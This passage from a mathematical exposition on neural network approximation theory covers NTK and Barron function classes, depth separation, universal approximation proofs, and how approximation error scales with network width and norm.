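The NTK class is larger, but in three or more dimensions it excludes the single neuron too. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proves that, on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network has the same RKHS as the kernel exp(−c|x − y|). This space consists of the functions with d/2 square-integrable derivatives, where fractional orders are defined by how fast a function's amplitudes fall with frequency. A single ReLU neuron has a kink, so its amplitudes fall like 1/k² at frequency k. For s of its derivatives to be square-integrable, the sum of k^(2s)/k⁴ must be finite, which requires s < 3/2. Setting s = d/2 gives d < 3, so the space contains the neuron only when d = 2.

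Adding layers does not help, since the result holds for any depth. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) derives the same equality from the decay of the kernels' eigenvalues. Extending the domain beyond the sphere does not help either. According to *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), the two-layer NTK without biases then gives the functions |x|g(x/|x|), with g from the class on the sphere. A neuron without a bias has this form, so it is in the larger class only if its restriction to the sphere is in the class there. Biases act like an extra input that always equals 1, which raises the required number of derivatives to (d + 1)/2 and excludes the single neuron for d ≥ 2.

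Wojtowytsch and E tested this case numerically by training models of width 1,500 on 10,000 samples from a single-neuron target. The risk fell at roughly t⁻² when all weights were trained, largely regardless of dimension, but fell much more slowly in high dimension when the hidden weights were fixed at their random initial values.

### Distances, maxima and bumps

For networks with biases and three inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) class on a bounded region consists of the functions whose second derivatives are square-integrable.

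| Function of three inputs | Finite ReLU network | Barron space | NTK class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | Yes, two layers | Yes | No |
| Difference of two distances | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest coordinate | Yes, three layers | No | No |
| Pyramid | Yes, three layers | No | No |
| Smooth bump | No | Yes | Yes |

Let p be a fixed nonzero point in three dimensions, and consider the difference of distances |x − p| − |x + p|. If w is a random direction, the average of σ(w·v) is |v|/4, so |x − p| equals four times the average of σ(w·x − w·p), which is an infinitely wide network with bounded weights. |x + p| has the same form, so the difference is also such a network. No finite ReLU network of any depth equals the difference, because finite ReLU networks are piecewise linear and the difference, like the square function, is curved. Its second derivatives grow only like one over the distance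 to p or −p near those points, which is square-integrable in three dimensions.

A network with a second hidden layer can compute the largest coordinate with only a few neurons. For two inputs, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + σ(x₁ − x₂). If u is this value, the maximum of three inputs is x₃ + σ(u − x₃). No two-layer network of finite norm can represent the maximum of three inputs, because it has a kink on the part of the plane x₁ = x₂ where x₃ is smaller than both, but not where x₃ is larger. E and Wojtowytsch prove that the kinks of a Barron function lie on at most countably many flat sets, such as points, lines and planes, and *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* (2026) adds that the kink does not change its form along such a set. A kink in a Barron function therefore cannot stop partway across a plane. E and Wojtowytsch's theorem also rules out the distance to a circle, because its kink follows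 a curve.

A bump that vanishes outside a bounded region may or may not be realizable, depending on the region the inputs come from. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| − |x₃|) is not a Barron function, because its creases end at its base. But if all the inputs lie under the pyramid, it equals 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| − |x₃|, which six neurons and a constant can represent, so it is a Barron function there.

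A smooth bump, on the other hand, can be a Barron function on the whole space. Let f(x) = (1 − |x|²)³ inside the unit ball and zero outside. For a random direction w, the number w·x is uniform between −|x| and |x|. The average of an even function h(w·x) is therefore the integral of h from 0 to |x|, divided by |x|. We need this to equal f(x), so h must be the derivative of t(1 − t²)³:

h(t) = (1 − t²)²(1 − 7t²) for |t| < 1, and zero otherwise

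Integration by parts gives h(t) = ∫ h″(b)σ(t − b) db, where b runs from −1 to 1, so h is a mixture of ReLUs. Averaging h(w·x) over w then gives f as an infinitely wide two-layer network whose output weights have total absolute value below 70. Outside the ball, the neurons' contributions cancel exactly.

### Realizability depends on depth

The largest coordinate and the pyramid are realizable with three layers but not with two. Realizability requires exact equality, so a two-layer network of moderate norm might still approximate them closely enough. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) address this possibility in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They measure representation cost at depth L by the sum of squared weights, divided by L. Earlier work by Ongie and co-authors had found functions with finite cost at depth three and infinite cost at depth two, but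 left open what happens when the network only has to approximate the function on a bounded region.

Their answer builds on a family of functions that Daniely introduced in 2017. Each function takes a pair of unit vectors in d dimensions and oscillates rapidly as their inner product changes. A three-layer network can approximate these functions with a number of neurons polynomial in d. Unless its weights are enormous, a two-layer network needs a width of at least 2^(c d log d), for some constant c > 0, even to reach a fixed accuracy.

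Parkinson and colleagues turn this statement about width into one about norm by sampling neurons. If a two-layer network of any width has representation cost R, then some two-layer network with slightly more than 3R²/ε² neurons and a similar cost approximates it to within ε in root mean square. For a cost of 100 and an error of 0.1, this is about three million neurons, whatever the dimension. If Daniely's functions had a moderate cost at depth two, narrow two-layer networks could approximate them, which would contradict the bound on width. Their cost at depth two is therefore also 2^(Ω(d log d)), while at depth three it is polynomial in d.

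In Daniely's example, the oscillating function is a sine. *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* notes that sufficiently smooth functions agree with Barron functions on bounded closed sets, so this target is a Barron function in every dimension. It is therefore realizable at depth two with finite norm, but no polynomial in the dimension d bounds that norm.

The gap carries over to learning. Parkinson and colleagues construct a two-layer network that fits n samples of a hard target with a weight norm that grows only mildly with n. A learner that minimizes the weight norm will choose a network whose norm is no larger, and that is too small to approximate the target unless n is exponential in d. The three-layer learner needs only polynomially many samples for this target, and the same is true for any function that the two-layer learner can learn from polynomially many samples.

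### A transformer theorem that assumes realizability

In *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, Yang (2025) derives scaling laws for transformers in the kernel regime. The proof that the approximation error vanishes as the transformer grows assumes that the target lies in the RKHS of the transformer's NTK. Yang adds that this assumption is "automatically satisfied" if the target is a transformer of the same architecture, even if its weights differ.

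The single neuron is a counterexample. In a transformer with one block where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token attends only to itself. If a vector x with d entries represents that token, the block computes x plus a two-layer ReLU network applied to x. If only one neuron in the target transformer has a nonzero output weight, subtracting x, as Yang does, leaves a single neuron times a fixed vector as the target on first tokens. The attention weights have no effect on these tokens, so the transformer's NTK reduces to that of a two-layer ReLU network. For d ≥ 3, the RKHS of this NTK does not contain the neuron. The full target is therefore not in the transformer's RKHS either, because if it were, its restriction to first tokens would be in the RKHS of the restricted kernel.

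The smallest GPT-2 model, which Yang uses in experiments, represents each token by 768 numbers. With one block of that size, membership in the RKHS would require 384 square-integrable derivatives, but a neuron has fewer than one and a half. The remark also fails if the kernel of a finite random network replaces its infinite-width average, because functions in that kernel's RKHS can bend or jump only where one of the m initial neurons switches on, and a neuron with other weights switches on elsewhere.

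Text with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has only finitely many possible sequences. If the kernel matrix on all of them is positive definite, every target belongs to the RKHS, so assuming realizability excludes nothing. Any useful guarantee then has to come from the size of the target's norm, which does not appear in Yang's bound of M⁻² on the approximation error of a model with M parameters.

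To guarantee that the network can fit the training data, Yang also needs the kernel matrix on those data to be positive definite. This holds if no two attention outputs point in the same direction. Text can violate this condition. In TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories used in Yang's experiments, two stories that open with the same words have identical attention outputs for those words. The matrix is then singular, and the same opening can have two different labels because the stories later diverge.

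The theorem still holds for targets that satisfy its premise, but the counterexample removes Yang's reason for expecting ordinary transformers to satisfy it. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) assumes less in its analysis of transformers in the kernel regime, replacing membership with a source condition that measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel.

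## Universal approximation theorems for feedforward networks

Universal approximation theorems cover every continuous target, including those outside the infinite-width class. In this section, the activation σ is any continuous function unless the text specifies the ReLU.

Let K be a bounded closed set of inputs. For every continuous function g on K and every ε > 0, there are a width m and weights such that

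|g(x) − Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K, with the sum over i = 1, …, m

Universal approximation holds exactly when the activation function σ is not a polynomial. Cybenko; Funahashi; and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published the first versions of the theorem in 1989, mainly for sigmoids. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken found the exact condition in 1993. *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) collects these theorems and their proofs.

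The width may depend on both g and ε, and as Zhao points out, the theorem does not provide one width for all targets. For ReLU networks, no such width exists. A ReLU network with one input and width m has at most m + 1 straight pieces. Let g be a zigzag that alternates between 1 and −1 at m + 3 points. A network whose error on g is less than 1 must change sign at least m + 2 times, but each straight piece crosses zero at most once. Every network of width m therefore has an error of at least 1 on g, which is no better than the constant zero.

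The set K has to be bounded. Telgarsky gives the example of approximating a sine on the whole real line. A finite ReLU network is a straight line beyond its last kink, so its error there reaches at least 1. The target has to be continuous because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. Under mean squared error, the target only has to be square-integrable, because continuous functions can approximate any such function arbitrarily well in that sense. If the maximum error is below ε, the mean squared error is below ε² for every distribution of inputs on K, so the theorem applies directly to the excess risk in regression.

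### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko argued by contradiction. Let S be the set of all finite-width networks on K, and suppose S is not dense, so that some continuous function stays a positive distance away from all of them. The Hahn–Banach theorem then provides a nonzero continuous linear functional that vanishes on S. A linear functional is a rule that assigns a number to each function and respects sums and multiples. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions on K is integration against a finite signed measure μ on the inputs. Each neuron belongs to S, so

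∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all w and b

even though μ is not zero. Cybenko called an activation discriminatory if only the zero measure satisfies this equation. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the theorem in that general form, for any continuous discriminatory σ.

It remains to show that sigmoids, which tend to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, are discriminatory. Consider the neuron σ(λ(w·x + b) + φ) and let λ grow. Its output tends to 1 where w·x + b is positive and to 0 where it is negative, and it stays at σ(φ) on the hyperplane between them. The outputs are bounded, so we can take the limit inside the integral:

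μ(half-space) + σ(φ) μ(hyperplane) = 0 for every φ

Since σ takes at least two different values, both measures must be zero. If μ were a positive measure, this would already imply μ = 0, because some half-space contains all of K. But μ is signed, so positive and negative mass could still cancel in every half-space. To rule this out, fix a direction w. A slab perpendicular to w is the difference of two half-spaces, so it also has measure zero. Functions that are constant on thin slabs approximate any continuous function of w·x, so ∫ h(w·x) dμ(x) = 0 for every continuous h. Taking h to be cosine and then sine shows that the Fourier transform of μ vanishes at w. Since w was arbitrary, the transform vanishes everywhere, so μ = 0 by uniqueness of the Fourier transform, which contradicts the choice of μ.

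The proof uses every premise. Because K is compact, the Riesz theorem holds in this form, and because σ is continuous, neurons are continuous functions on K. Unlimited width makes S closed under addition, since two networks can be added by placing their neurons side by side. Berzal identifies this as a hidden assumption, because networks of one fixed width do not form a vector space. Unlimited hidden weights allow λ to grow. The proof never constructs a network, so it gives no estimate of m.

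The ReLU σ is unbounded, but σ(z) − σ(z − 1) is 0 for z ≤ 0, rises to 1 at z = 1, and stays there. Two ReLUs can therefore replace each sigmoid, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks.

### A construction with ReLUs

With one input, we can build the network directly. For every ε > 0, a continuous function g on the interval from 0 to 1 has a distance δ > 0 such that g changes by at most ε between any two points no more than δ apart. We cut the interval into pieces no longer than δ and join the values of g at the cuts by straight lines. At any x, this chain of lines is a weighted average of two values of g that are both within ε of g(x), so the chain is also within ε of g(x). A ReLU network produces the chain with one neuron per piece and one for the constant, as with the chain for x².

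The function √x is harder to approximate because it is infinitely steep at zero. With pieces of length h, the largest error is √h/4 and occurs in the first piece. An error of 0.01 requires h = 0.0016, or 625 equal pieces, the first with slope 25.

With several inputs, the construction uses ridge functions, which have the form h(w·x) and vary in only one direction. Since K is bounded, w·x stays within a bounded interval, and neurons with hidden weights along w can reproduce h to any accuracy. Sums of ridge functions can vary in many directions. For example,

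x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

When the coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a chain of ten line segments overestimates each square by at most 0.04. The two errors partly cancel, so a network with 22 neurons computes the product to within 0.01.

For a general continuous target, Telgarsky follows a proof by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that starts with cosine neurons. The identity 2 cos(y) cos(z) = cos(y + z) + cos(y − z) turns a product of two cosine networks into another cosine network. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family of continuous functions on K is dense if it is closed under sums, multiples and products, contains the constants, and has a function that takes different values at any two given distinct points. A cosine neuron with zero hidden weights is a constant, and for distinct points x and x′, the neuron cos((z − x′)·(x − x′)/|x − x′|²), as a function of z, equals 1 at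 x′ and cos(1) at x. Some finite sum of cosines therefore lies within ε/2 of the target. Each cosine is a ridge function, so ReLU chains can replace all of them with a total added error of at most ε/2.

### Why the activation must not be a polynomial

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every neuron, and so every sum of neurons, is a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs. For example, a network with σ(z) = z² and one input can only produce quadratics. The best quadratic approximation to x³ on [−1, 1] is 3x/4, which has a maximum error of 1/4, and adding neurons does not reduce this error. The NTK class has the same problem, because the derivatives of such a network with respect to its weights are also polynomials of bounded degree. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) analyses the NTK classes of many activations on the sphere, including polynomial ones.

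For the converse, suppose first that σ is smooth and not a polynomial. The difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h

is a network of two neurons, and it tends to xσ′(wx + b) as h shrinks. Taking k such differences and setting w = 0 gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. If that derivative were zero for every b, σ would be a polynomial. For some b it is not zero, so networks come arbitrarily close to x^k. This holds for every k, and Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on an interval. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) describes this route to universality. With several inputs, the same argument produces the powers (w·x)^k, whose combinations include all polynomials. If σ is only continuous, Leshno and co-authors first smooth it by averaging over small shifts.

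In this proof, the hidden weights w can be arbitrarily small, while the output weights grow like 1/h^k. Limiting only the hidden weights therefore preserves universality for smooth activations.

The requirement that σ not be a polynomial applies to networks with one hidden layer. For networks of fixed width and growing depth, *SUPN* (2025) restates a theorem by Kidger and Lyons that requires σ only to be non-affine and to satisfy a mild smoothness condition. σ can therefore be a nonlinear polynomial such as x², since each added layer can raise the degree of the network's output.

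### Fixed random features

Barron space contains every finite ReLU network, so it is dense by the classical theorem. The RKHS for fixed hidden weights generally does not contain even a single neuron, so its universality needs a separate proof.

Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, give one for a broad class of activations and weight distributions. They assume that σ is not a polynomial and grows no faster than some power |z|^k, that the hidden weights have a finite moment of order 2k, and that every open region of weight space has positive probability. As in Cybenko's proof, suppose a signed measure ν integrates every function in the RKHS to zero. Each of these functions has the form E[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)], so exchanging the two integrals gives

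E[a(w, b) F(w, b)] = 0 for every a with finite mean square, where F(w, b) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dν(x)

Choosing a = F shows that F is zero with probability one. Since F is continuous and no open region has probability zero, F is zero everywhere. The integral of every possible neuron against ν is therefore zero, and the classical theorem implies that ν = 0.

The growth and moment conditions make the integrals finite. The condition on open regions extends the conclusion from typical neurons to all neurons. Sun and colleagues weaken this condition for the ReLU. Because multiplying w and b by c > 0 multiplies F by c, the hidden weights need only be drawn from a sphere or ellipsoid around the origin, as long as the distribution covers all of it. Infinitely wide ReLU networks with hidden weights of unit size are therefore universal. For bounded features such as these, a large enough finite sample of random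 neurons can also approximate the target function in mean squared error with high probability.

### The neural tangent kernel

If training adjusts the output weights along with the hidden ones, the NTK class contains the fixed-weight class, so it is dense whenever that class is. *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation* (Ji, Telgarsky and Xian, 2019) studies a more restrictive case, in which the output weights are fixed signs and the hidden weights may move only slightly from their random initial values.

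The construction begins with an infinitely wide linearized network in which each neuron with initial weights w moves by a vector T(w) of length at most B. A finite network draws m neurons at random and multiplies their sum by ε/√m. Each neuron is displaced by T(w)/(ε√m), so that after this scaling it contributes T(w)/m, as it should in an average over m neurons.

To find a suitable T, Ji and colleagues blur the target with a narrow Gaussian, which changes it only slightly. They use the Fourier transform to write the blurred function as a mixture of cosines, then write each cosine as an integral of step functions, which are the derivatives of ReLUs. Finally, they reweight the step functions to match the Gaussian initialization. Some of the necessary weights are rare under this distribution, and neurons with those weights have to move further to compensate. Reweighting directly would give a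 width of about 1/δ^(d/δ), up to constants in the exponent, where δ is again a distance over which the target changes by at most ε. Rescaling the Gaussian reduces this to roughly 1/δ^(10d).

Nearly the same proof gives a width of roughly 1/δ^(2d) neurons for an ordinary shallow ReLU network. With three inputs and δ = 0.1, this is 10⁶, compared with 10³⁰ for the NTK. Both widths are sufficient, but Ji and colleagues leave open whether the NTK needs more neurons. The larger number may be an artifact of the construction, which moves only the biases and not the other hidden weights.

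### Networks without biases

Whether a network is universal can depend on the bias b. The ReLU is σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so without a bias each neuron σ(w·x) is the sum of a linear function and an even function, meaning one with the same value at x and −x. A two-layer network of any width, with any weights, is also such a sum. On the unit sphere, spherical harmonics of odd degree three or higher are odd functions, so they are orthogonal to every even function, and they are also orthogonal to every linear function. The network therefore has no component along these harmonics and cannot approximate them.

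Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, prove this result and use cos(3θ) on the circle as an example. The best bias-free approximation to this function is the zero function, in both mean square and maximum error. For maximum error, this follows from comparing a bias-free network f with the target at 0°, 120° and 240°, where the target equals 1, and at the opposite angles, where it equals −1. Subtracting f(−x) from f(x) removes the even part and leaves a linear function, so the differences at the first three angles sum to zero. The network therefore misses the target by at least 1 at one or more of the six points.

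A finite training set can hide this failure. Basri and colleagues fitted the output weights of a network with 2,000 random hidden neurons to 51 points of cos(3θ). The network matched every point using even frequencies, so it swung wildly between them. They also trained the hidden weights of 4,000 neurons by gradient descent on 1,001 points, but 1,800 iterations had no significant effect on the error for odd frequencies of three and above.

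The NTK shows the same gap. Let t = x·x′ for two inputs of length one. If only the hidden weights move, the bias-free kernel is

t(π − arccos t)/(2π) = t/4 + t arcsin(t)/(2π)

The function t arcsin(t) is even, so the kernel's power series contains t and even powers but no t³, t⁵ or higher odd powers. Adding a trainable bias that starts at zero changes the kernel, after rescaling, to (t + 1)(π − arccos t)/(4π), whose power series has a positive coefficient for every power of t. A positive coefficient for t^j puts every monomial of degree j into the RKHS, so the class contains all polynomials and is dense. Telgarsky proves the universality of the NTK with a bias similarly, but suggests that inputs of length one should make the bias unnecessary. For two-layer ReLU networks on the whole sphere, the theorem by Basri and colleagues rules this out. The theorem also implies that the NTK class of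 the bias-free two-layer network does not equal the RKHS of exp(−c|x − y|), as it does for other networks covered by that equality.

A second hidden layer applies the ReLU to functions that are partly even, so its outputs are no longer always the sum of a linear function and an even function. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) omits the bias in deeper networks because experiments indicate that these networks are universal without it.

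### What density guarantees

If a class is dense, the infimum of the error over the class, with no limit on the norm, is zero for every continuous target, realizable or not.

Density does not ensure that any member of the class attains the infimum, and it does not bound the norm. The function √x shows both. Suppose a network stays within ε of √x on the interval from 0 to 1. Between x = 0 and x = 16ε², √x rises by 4ε, so the network rises by at least 2ε, and its slope somewhere reaches 1/(8ε). The Barron norm is at least as large as the slope, so an error of 0.001 requires a norm of at least 125, and each tenfold reduction in error multiplies this bound by ten. No function of finite norm equals √x. For continuous targets in d dimensions, Bailey and colleagues prove that a total weight of order (d/δ)^(O(d)) is enough.

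There is no general approximation rate either. The zigzag example shows that, for every width, there is a target with values between −1 and 1 that no ReLU network of that width approximates well. Rates require more information about the target, such as how many derivatives it has or whether its Barron norm is finite.

Universality can still help prove results about learning. Sun and colleagues prove that regression on random ReLU features is universally consistent, meaning its risk approaches the lowest possible value as the data and the number of features grow. They pick a function f₀ in the RKHS close to the target and apply a standard bound on the estimation error. The limit on the output weights must be at least twice the norm of f₀. Since this norm depends on the unknown target, a user cannot determine from the theorem how much data to collect.

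Finally, density does not provide a way to find the weights. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on approximation theory, mentions fractal-like functions that deep networks can represent efficiently but do not learn in practice.

### Polynomials and lookup tables are universal too

The same essay raises an objection to treating universality as an explanation of why neural networks work. Polynomials are also universal, as are lookup tables, which divide the inputs into small cells and store one value per cell. For a target known only to be continuous, a table with cells of side δ has about 1/δ^d entries, fewer than the roughly 1/δ^(2d) neurons in the bound by Ji and colleagues for shallow ReLU networks.

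*An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that, for some activations, a single neuron is enough to approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Such an activation is easy to construct for inputs between 0 and 1. The polynomials with rational coefficients can be listed as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The activation σ(z) is defined to equal pₙ(z − 2n) for z between 2n and 2n + 1, with straight lines connecting these pieces. The neuron σ(x + 2n) then equals pₙ(x), so it acts as a lookup table in which the bias 2n selects the polynomial. This is enough because these polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on [0, 1].

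According to the essay, only bounds that depend on the target can distinguish one approximating class from another. One example is a target consisting of a single ReLU neuron with 20 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and hidden weights whose absolute values sum to 1. A ReLU network represents this target exactly with one neuron. A lookup table with an error of 0.01 and equal cubic cells of side 0.02 has 100 cells per coordinate, or 10⁴⁰ entries in total. A polynomial needs degree 14 for about the same accuracy, and a general polynomial of that degree in 20 variables has about 1.4 billion coefficients. Polynomials are better for the target x₁³, which they represent with a single term, while a ReLU network of finite width can only approximate it.

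## How fast the error falls as width and norm grow

Width m and norm κ limit a network in different ways, as the function √x shows. On the interval from 0 to 1, approximate √x by a chain of m straight pieces with joints on the curve at x = (i/m)⁴ for i = 0, 1, …, m. The pieces are shortest near zero, where √x is steepest, and the largest error is below 1/(2m²). Eight neurons can make eight such pieces, which bring the error under 0.01, while pieces of equal length need 625 to reach 0.01. But the first piece has slope m², so the network needs a large norm even though it needs few neurons.

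A target in Barron space has a fixed norm, so we only need to know how many neurons suffice for a given accuracy. If the target is outside the space, we also need to know how much norm that accuracy requires. Below, "error" means root mean squared error unless stated otherwise.

### Sampling neurons from a Barron function

Let f be a Barron function of norm κ. As before, scale its neurons so that each has |w|₁ + |b| = 1 and an output weight of κ or −κ. Now draw m neurons independently from this distribution and let f_m be the average of their contributions. At an input x, a single neuron contributes ±κσ(w·x + b). The mean of this contribution is f(x), and its absolute value is at most κ, because |w·x + b| ≤ |w|₁ + |b| = 1 when the coordinates of x lie between −1 and 1. Its variance is therefore at most κ², and averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m:

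E[(f_m(x) − f(x))²] ≤ κ²/m

This holds at every x, so it also holds on average over any distribution of inputs. At least one draw has an error no larger than the average over draws, so some network of width m has a mean squared error of at most κ²/m. Thus κ²/ε² neurons are enough for a root mean squared error of ε. With κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,500 neurons, regardless of the input dimension. The path norm of the sampled network stays at κ as m grows.

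The sampling bound can still depend on the dimension through κ. For the bell curve in ten dimensions, the Fourier condition gave a norm of at most about 137, and the sampling bound then needs 1.9 million neurons to guarantee the same accuracy.

The argument goes back to Maurey, and Barron was the first to use it for neural networks, as Siegel and Xu (2021) recount in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks*, use a similar argument to show that the maximum error over the unit ball also falls like m^(−1/2).

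### The sharp rate for ReLU networks

Independent draws are wasteful because several can produce nearly the same neuron. A neuron has d + 1 hidden weights and scaling removes one degree of freedom, so the scaled neurons form a d-dimensional surface. If we divide this surface into about m cells of width h = m^(−1/d) and sample within each cell separately, only the differences between neurons in the same cell contribute to the variance. For ReLU neurons these differences are of order h, so the error falls to order m^(−1/2−1/d).

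Siegel and Xu improve on this by interpolating. Away from its kink, a ReLU neuron depends linearly on its hidden weights, so a few fixed neurons in a cell nearly reproduce all the others there. The interpolation fails mainly in a strip of width about h around the kink, where it is off by about h. The remainder therefore has a root mean square of order h·√h = m^(−3/(2d)), and only this remainder has to be sampled. The error is then of order

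κ m^(−1/2−3/(2d))

Bach had already obtained this rate from a theorem on approximating certain convex bodies by sums of line segments. Siegel and Xu add the matching lower bound for networks with bounded weights in two or more dimensions. Specifying an arbitrary Barron function of norm 1 to this accuracy takes roughly m bits, and m neurons with bounded weights can encode only slightly more than that. In one dimension the formula gives m^(−2), the rate found for the square function.

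With d = 12, the exponent is 0.625. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 with a norm of 5 takes about 520 neurons instead of 2,500. But the constants may be large, and the gain shrinks as the dimension grows. With a thousand inputs, the exponent is 0.5015. *Deep lifts* uses the rate in the equivalent form (κ/ε)^(2d/(d+3)) to calculate how deep its converted networks must be.

### Lower bounds for targets outside Barron space

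If the target has infinite Barron norm, one can approximate it by a Barron function of norm κ and then sample neurons from that function. The first step introduces an error that increasing the width does not reduce.

E and Wojtowytsch prove that this error can fall very slowly. There is a function on the unit cube with slope at most 1 for which the error does not fall at any rate faster than κ^(−2/(d−2)). They conjectured that a similar bound holds for functions with more derivatives. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, prove one for r continuous derivatives, where r is a whole number below d/2. The limiting rate is

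κ^(−2r/(d−2r))

and it applies to every Lipschitz activation. Having fewer than d/2 derivatives therefore does not guarantee that a function belongs to Barron space.

Both proofs compare how well a finite set of points can estimate an integral. The estimate is a function's average over n random points in the cube. For ReLU networks, the largest error among all Barron functions of norm κ is on average at most 2κ√(2 log(2d)/n), or about 5κ/√n when d = 12. The error can be much larger for functions with only r derivatives. The points leave gaps of width about n^(−1/d), and a function ψ with derivatives bounded by 1 can vanish near every point and still reach a height of order n^(−r/d) in the gaps. Its average over the points is zero, so the error equals the size of its integral, which is of order n^(−r/d).

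Suppose a Barron function f of norm κ stays within ε of ψ everywhere. Replacing ψ by f changes the integral by at most ε and the average over the points by at most ε, so

c n^(−r/d) ≤ 2ε + Cκ n^(−1/2)

for some constants c and C. Because r/d is below 1/2, the last term falls faster in n than the left side. Choose n so that the last term equals half the left side, which makes κ of order n^(1/2−r/d). Then ε is at least of order n^(−r/d), and in terms of κ this is κ^(−2r/(d−2r)). A small mean squared error does not control the values at individual points, so for that case the proofs average over small balls around the points instead.

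The hard function ψ in this argument depends on κ. To obtain one function that stays hard as κ grows, E and Wojtowytsch add infinitely many such functions, with scales so far apart that they do not interfere. Their construction guarantees a large error only at widely spaced norms, which are, up to a constant factor, 16, about 10¹⁶, about 10²³¹ and so on. Between those norms the function might be easy to approximate. E and Wojtowytsch describe the result as only a "worst case curse of dimensionality", and neither paper gives an explicit example. This limitation does not affect guarantees for all functions with r bounded derivatives, since at every large κ some function in that class is hard to approximate.

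Depth does not remove the obstacle for Lipschitz targets. E and Wojtowytsch extend their bound to ReLU networks with several hidden layers and a bounded path norm. Each extra layer doubles the constant C, so in this bound adding a layer helps no more than doubling κ.

### Upper bounds and the threshold for membership

Yang and Zhou show how much norm is enough for ReLU networks. They transfer the target from the unit ball to a sphere of the same dimension, write it as a sum of spherical harmonics, and smoothly cut off the frequencies above about K. If the target has r bounded derivatives, this costs an error of order K^(−r). The amplitude of a ReLU neuron at frequency k falls like k^(−(d+3)/2), so the output weights have to exceed the target's own amplitudes by a factor k^((d+3)/2). The norm of the truncated function is then at most of order K^((d+3)/2−r). Eliminating K gives an error of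 order

κ^(−2r/(d+3−2r)) for r below (d + 3)/2

Bach had proved the case r = 1 up to a logarithmic factor.

The same calculation shows that if r exceeds (d + 3)/2, the norm stays bounded as K grows, and the target itself is a Barron function. Na and Yang cite older results showing that more than d/2 + 1 continuous derivatives suffice. For whole numbers r the two conditions agree, except that in odd dimensions Yang and Zhou settle the borderline case r = (d + 3)/2 only when this number is even. The Fourier condition's threshold of d/2 + 2 is half a derivative stricter than (d + 3)/2. *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026) gives the general threshold, d/2 + s, for the spectral Barron space of order s.

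For ReLU networks, the error in Yang and Zhou's upper bound falls more slowly than Na and Yang's lower bound would allow. The neuron count below confirms that the slower rate is correct for the class as a whole. Na and Yang's argument covers all Lipschitz activations and relies on the n^(−1/2) accuracy of random points. Replacing this with the sharper n^(−1/2−3/(2d)) in the same calculation gives exactly the exponent 2r/(d + 3 − 2r).

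With 12 inputs, Na and Yang's bound implies that cutting the error tenfold takes a norm about 100,000 times as large when the smoothness r is 1, but only about 1.6 times as large when r is 5. The table compares these factors with those for ReLU networks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Derivatives r | Norm factor, Na and Yang's lower bound | Norm factor, Yang and Zhou's ReLU rate | Width factor, ReLU |
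|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3,200,000 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 250 |
| 7 | No bound | 1.2 | 52 |
| 8 | Target is realizable | Target is realizable | 40 |

### Combining norm and width

The last column follows from putting the two steps together. Suppose first that the error really does fall like κ^(−2r/(d−2r)). An error of ε then needs a norm of order ε^(−(d−2r)/(2r)), and the sampling bound turns this into a width of

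m ≈ κ²/ε² ≈ ε^(−(d−2r)/r − 2) = ε^(−d/r)

ReLU networks need a larger norm, but the sharp width rate offsets this. For these networks κ/ε is of order ε^(−(d+3)/(2r)), and raising it to the power 2d/(d + 3) again gives a width of order ε^(−d/r). For r = 1 the width is of order ε^(−d), compared with roughly ε^(−2d) in Ji and colleagues' bound for shallow networks.

This is the classical curse of dimensionality. A lookup table that stores a polynomial in each cell of side ε^(1/r) reaches the same accuracy, also with about ε^(−d/r) cells. No choice of weights lets a shallow ReLU network do substantially better on the whole class. Yang and Zhou deduce this from a result by Maiorov and Ratsaby about pseudo-dimension, which is the largest number of points at which a class can realize every pattern of values above and below some set of thresholds. Any class of pseudo-dimension N has error at least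 of order N^(−r/d) on some function with r bounded derivatives. For ReLU networks of width m, N is at most of order m log m. The norm rate is optimal too, because a better one, combined with the sharp width rate, would beat this limit.

Individual targets outside Barron space, such as √x, can need far fewer neurons. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) gives a large class of examples by showing that shallow networks reach the rate m^(−1/2) for every function with finite ∫ (1 + |ξ|)^(1/2) |f̂(ξ)| dξ. Some of these functions are not Lipschitz, so they have infinite Barron norm. A large norm can still slow training, and Na and Yang convert their norm bound into a lower bound on training time.

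### Fixed features and Barron targets

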